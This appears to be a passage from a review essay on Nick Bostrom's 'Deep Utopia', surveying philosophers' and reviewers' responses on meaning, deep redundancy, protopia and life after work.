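An encompassing purpose, as Chace explains it, absorbs much of a person's time and energy. Golf can do that, but it fails the third condition because a golfer's reasons for playing come from ordinary life. A monk's devotion to God would meet all three conditions if God exists and wants that devotion. Loving the good would also qualify if it filled someone's life and if goodness itself gave them a strong reason from beyond their daily affairs, though the claim about goodness is probably the most debatable step. The definition doesn't require the person to produce anything, so such a meaning could survive deep redundancy.

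Chace attributes the theory of encompassing, transcendental purpose to Metz, while Hammerton attributes it to Bostrom. Hammerton appears to be right, since the Goodreads reader lists it by name among the book's own ideas and Metz's summary of his theory contains nothing like the three conditions. Metz mentions purpose and transcendence among the things people have in mind when they talk about meaning in life, which may explain the confusion.

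Most objective theories set stricter conditions for meaning than Bostrom's does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they typically require a person to be doing something, though deliberating or seeing things in a certain way can count. Some philosophers have recently questioned this requirement, arguing that being loved, or even resting, can give a life some meaning. Few philosophers regard the "experience machine", a hypothetical device that gives people whatever experiences they like, as a source of meaning. Bostrom's proposal differs from it because the good things in deep utopia would be real, while someone in the machine may love things that don't exist.

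### Weighing pleasure against meaning

Hammerton accepts that Bostrom has found at least one plausible theory on which life in utopia could be highly meaningful, but complains that Bostrom doesn't systematically defend it against its rivals. If the theory is wrong, Bostrom can still say that immense pleasure and beauty might make up for a shortage of meaning. Hammerton replies that this requires an account of how to weigh different sources of value, which Bostrom doesn't give.

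Metz treats happiness and meaning as distinct goods that each help to make a life worth choosing, which leaves open how much of one can replace the other. If the two simply add up, enough pleasure could make up for any loss of meaning, but not if a good life requires some minimum of meaning. The end of disease and other suffering would also have to be weighed, and Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that getting rid of "all the bad stuff" might be reason enough to want utopia. Hammerton suggests that Bostrom could defend himself by saying that he never meant to go into the technicalities of value theory. But without some view of how to weigh these goods, nobody can say whether Peer has made a good bargain.

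## How reviewers responded

Reviewers argued with Bostrom about the solved world and how he wrote the book, but they mostly did not dispute the distinction between shallow and deep redundancy. Chace calls it "helpful". Hammerton uses it in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews to explain what most of the book is about, and Smith names deep redundancy as the problem that would follow a revolution in happiness. The Kirkus review mentions only shallow redundancy. The Economist and Arena Magazine discuss machines that outdo human parents but use neither term, and the remaining reviewers write about the book more generally. Some of the reviewers' objections to the solved world could therefore be right without counting against deep redundancy.

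### Favorable verdicts

Kirkus gave the book a starred review, calling Bostrom "a marvelously energetic prose stylist" and highlighting his remark that more people cheer a soccer goal than cheer the eradication of a disease. If Bostrom is right, people can be enthusiastic about things that aren't very serious, which is mildly encouraging for life in a solved world. Alexander also liked the prose, especially a passage about why people miss their childhood, and thought the story about the students was a welcome distraction in a 468-page work of philosophy.

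Thaddeus Metz, whose theory of meaning Bostrom examines, calls the book "Brilliant! Hilarious, poignant, insightful, clever, important" in a quotation on Bostrom's web page. Authors choose such quotations to sell books, and we can't tell from this one whether Metz accepts Bostrom's use of his theory.

Hammerton praises the discussion of leisure culture most, calling it "especially poignant and persuasive" and its case studies of historical precedents interesting. That discussion is about life after paid work, so the part he finds most convincing concerns shallow redundancy.

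The Economist explores Bostrom's ideas more than it judges them. It supports his confidence in games by pointing out that interest in chess has grown since 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. But most chess players also have jobs or care for families, so we can't infer from their enthusiasm that games could fill most of a life. The Economist leaves open how long people would be happy moving from one passion to the next.

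### Whether problems would run out

Chace finds the solved world implausible because every past solution has revealed several new problems. He prefers what the technology writer Kevin Kelly calls a protopia, where everything is very good and gets a little better each day without reaching a final state.

Bostrom gave a partial answer in an interview with Clearer Thinking. The host, Spencer Greenberg, told him about a tribe whose afterlife was supposedly just like normal life, except that the cows gave more milk. Bostrom replied that people in that afterlife might dream of another with sweeter fruit, then one with softer beds, and that enough of these steps would lead to a solved world. If so, a protopia would reach one too, unless its improvements became ever smaller. He also said that a long series of improvements can add up to something unattractive, as too much plastic surgery can, even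 though each step looks good on its own.

Chace's objection is also weaker against deep redundancy than against the solved world. Human effort can become unnecessary even if new problems keep appearing, as long as machines are better at dealing with them. If every cure revealed two new diseases and AI cured those too, there would always be more medicine to do but no need for human doctors.

Deciding what to aim for is a better candidate for a task that would stay with people. In *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, Kai Yao (2026) imagines AI that carries out every specified task flawlessly but has no authority to choose the purposes. People would still have to set goals, ask for reasons, challenge decisions and sometimes refuse to depend on the system. Yao calls the learning that preserves these abilities "post-instrumental", meaning that its main point is no longer to produce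 essays or code. Bostrom uses the term differently, and Yao isn't replying to him. Alexander makes the related suggestion that politics could be a source of meaning in a deep utopia, because there would still be open questions about how to live, and he complains that Bostrom barely discusses it.

Yao stipulates that people keep the authority, so a defender of Bostrom could ask why they wouldn't hand that over too. Even if they kept it, studying might still be redundant, because a brain edit could give voters all the understanding they needed and leave only the voting for them to do.

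In his Overcoming Bias post, Robin Hanson raises a different doubt about the premise. He says it is quite unlikely that creatures like us would long stay rich, at peace and in full control of a world that also contained vastly more capable beings. Bostrom's argument is conditional, so he could accept Hanson's odds. But the lower those odds are, the weaker his practical reason for writing the book, because the decisions he wants to prepare people for are less likely to arise.

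Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, thinks Bostrom's utopia is technically feasible but complains that the book offers little reassurance that we can get there safely. He still sees a use for the book, because it's hard to steer toward a good future by thinking only about bad ones.

### Whose purpose is at stake

Hanson also thinks the book is about people much like Bostrom, and he calls them "leftist academics in rich Western societies". He says people from other cultures or earlier centuries would find little in it about honor, triumph over enemies or having countless descendants. He compares Bostrom to people in the Soviet Union who supposedly wanted to find aliens because they assumed such intelligent beings would be communists.

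Hanson's examples would be hard to accommodate in a solved world. Triumph is a positional good, like owning the longest yacht, and if everyone wanted countless descendants, Malthus's worry about population would return. A taste for art and conversation is easier to satisfy for everyone at once, which may be part of why Bostrom's utopia looks solved to readers who share that taste. But some of the older values seem to resist redundancy rather well. A robot can't be brave on someone's behalf, for example, although that person would still need a real danger to face.

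McCluskey agrees with Hanson and quotes his line about academics. He thinks the values Bostrom tries to satisfy are mostly adaptations to recent conditions, and he expects his own feelings about purpose would change a great deal if he lived for millions of years. He notes that Bostrom briefly mentions Eastern cultures that discourage attachment to purpose, and can't see why Bostrom treats this as a minor detail when it seems stronger than the book's main points.

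The claim that wanting a purpose is a mistake would certainly be a more radical answer than artificial purposes or the gift of purpose. If it is true, deep redundancy takes away nothing worth having, but someone would have to show that it is true. People with autopotency could get rid of any desire they chose, including good ones, so being able to stop wanting a purpose wouldn't prove that they should.

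Bostrom concedes much of this diagnosis. He told Clearer Thinking that it is hard to form an opinion about such futures that reflects more than "your own idiosyncratic upbringing and personality" and gets closer to the "bedrock of value". His quiet values, such as honoring ancestors, do go somewhat beyond what an Oxford seminar usually discusses.

In *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life*, which the University of Texas republished in April 2026, the philosopher Harvey Lederman describes his dread that everyone may lose their job. He thinks that work which meets other people's needs is good in itself, so its disappearance would be a real loss. But he concludes that love, friendship and new works of art could more than make up for it, and he attributes much of his dread to the professional American culture that taught him to value achievement.

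Lederman compares the loss to the slow death of the dialects in Val Camonica, the Italian valley where his in-laws live. The dialects have words for every stage in the preparation of chestnuts, which people there once depended on for food. One can grieve for those words without wanting anyone to go back to a time when meals were uncertain. Lederman also answers Bostrom's argument about parenting. He says that much of what people do for each other meets small needs, and that the value of helping might outweigh the fact that a robot would do it better.

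Miloš Agatonović (2025) takes nearly the opposite view in the journal Humanology, arguing that Bostrom overlooks how meaning and values are "intrinsically tied to work". If work means a paid job, this objection is about shallow redundancy, and happily retired people are evidence against it. If work means any activity that produces something people need, the objection is about deep redundancy and is much harder to dismiss. Retirement is then no longer a counterexample, because retired people still cook and look after grandchildren.

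Ginevra Davis, in Arena Magazine, asks why the people in Bostrom's plastic utopia are still recognizably human. She argues that anyone who could redesign their own mind would probably do it, and that such a world would mostly contain non-biological minds and other new forms of life. Bostrom surely knows this, since he co-founded an international transhumanist organization. Hanson similarly complains that he would rather know what the more capable creatures would do.

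Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that we presumably don't want to insist on humans in exactly their current form "doing the same old human things" for millions of years. So he seems to agree with Davis about the eventual outcome. He may still have a reason to write about humans, because humans will have to decide whether to pursue that outcome, and they need to know what they would be giving up. It's also unclear that redesigning themselves would make people necessary again, because even if they could cook as well as the best machine, the machine could make dinner without them.

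### Whether the question deserves a book

Hammerton accepts both Bostrom's practical reason and his philosophical reason for asking about deep utopia, but complains that Bostrom never returns to them after the opening pages. Many readers will regard nanobots and brain editing as a low priority, and without reminders of what the discussion is for, they may not be convinced that deep redundancy is worth so much attention.

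Bostrom could have met this complaint fairly easily. The parenting example, for instance, can help parents today ask how much they value looking after a child for the child's welfare and how much for being needed. They may face that question when deciding how much help to accept from a machine or a grandparent.

Lucas Scripter's *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* (2026) poses a more serious challenge to the book's priorities. It places Bostrom's book among works about a distant future in which hardly any activity is necessary, and focuses instead on the transition, when many people have lost their jobs but many others still have theirs. Scripter reports Bostrom's argument that the harms of unemployment might not apply where nobody has worked for a long time, and allows for this, but points out that we don't live in such a world. Someone who loses a job while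 the neighbors keep theirs may feel like a failure, because the culture still treats a job as a sign of success. A new hobby may not make up for the loss, since much of the meaning people find in their work has built up over years of doing it.

Bostrom may still be right that deep redundancy is the harder philosophical problem. But readers told that job loss is the lesser problem could easily assume that it would also hurt less. For someone laid off during the transition, it could well hurt more than anything that happens to people who grow up in a solved world.

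### The interrupted lecture

The most common complaint is that the book has no answer. Bostrom goes looking for the meaning of life, but a dean stops the lecture before he can give it, which Chace calls a "huge swerve". Bostrom does warn readers beforehand that asking someone for the meaning of life is like asking them to recommend a shoe size, a passage Chace enjoyed. His fictional students joke that the answer "got lost in the literary upholstery". McCluskey suspects that the dean refers to the closure of Bostrom's institute at Oxford but finds the message too cryptic to decipher.

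The Spectator's *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024) describes the book as four or five books jammed into one. The reviewer can't fault any of the parts, and particularly likes the tale of the space heater, but thinks they don't fit together and that readers "don't go home with anything". The review quotes Bostrom's description of his views as "complicated and uncertain and pluralistic-leaning, and not yet properly developed".

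In his defense, Bostrom says he was preparing people to deliberate, not arguing for a thesis. He told Clearer Thinking that people's conclusions may depend on the attitude they start with, so he tried to encourage generosity and playfulness as well as supply useful concepts. This makes some sense of the dean's interruption. If the lecturer had announced the meaning of life, readers would probably have spent their time accepting or rejecting his answer.

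However, the defense doesn't cover everything Hammerton asks for. He wants Bostrom to conclude by saying what the preceding discussion has achieved, which Bostrom could have done without committing himself to a theory of meaning. Such a conclusion would presumably also be useful to a group deciding humanity's future.

Alexander complains that the book contains plenty of fiction but no story set in a deep utopia. His proposed test is whether a writer could describe people there whose lives we would recognize from the outside as happy and meaningful. After finishing the book, he isn't sure he could. He can imagine sports, communities and rituals, but not how all the parts of a world without limitations would work together.

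The test is partly unfair, because a good life can lack the trouble that stories usually need. But Alexander doesn't ask for an exciting story, and describing an ordinary Tuesday in detail would be a good way to find gaps in the theory. Bostrom's nearest attempt may be the three friends who go to lectures and then talk about them at the baths. In Kirkus Reviews' *Bostrom takes a playful dive into utopia*, he says you could almost see their days as "a fragment of utopia". The friends would easily pass Alexander's test, but they live in a post-work world at most, because they still have to listen to the lectures to learn what is in them.

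Alexander's favorite idea takes up only a few sentences of the book. Bostrom mentions zones without utopian technology, where a climber who fell into a crevasse on Everest could die. Alexander extends this to farming villages where people go hungry if the corn doesn't grow, and to simulations in which someone lives as Napoleon with little or no memory of utopia. He imagines an archipelago of places of varying difficulty that people could move between.

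In such a zone, effort would be necessary again in a way that it isn't in golf, because the farmer's hunger doesn't depend on anyone agreeing to follow a rule. But the farmer chose to go there, and if they can leave whenever they like, they can get a meal by leaving, so they need the corn only as long as they choose to stay. To make the need fully real, somebody would have to stop them from leaving. Alexander recognizes this problem in the case of the climber, who might lie dying in the crevasse and shout that they have changed their mind. He suggests agreeing on a safe word beforehand, and asks whether zones without one should be legal.
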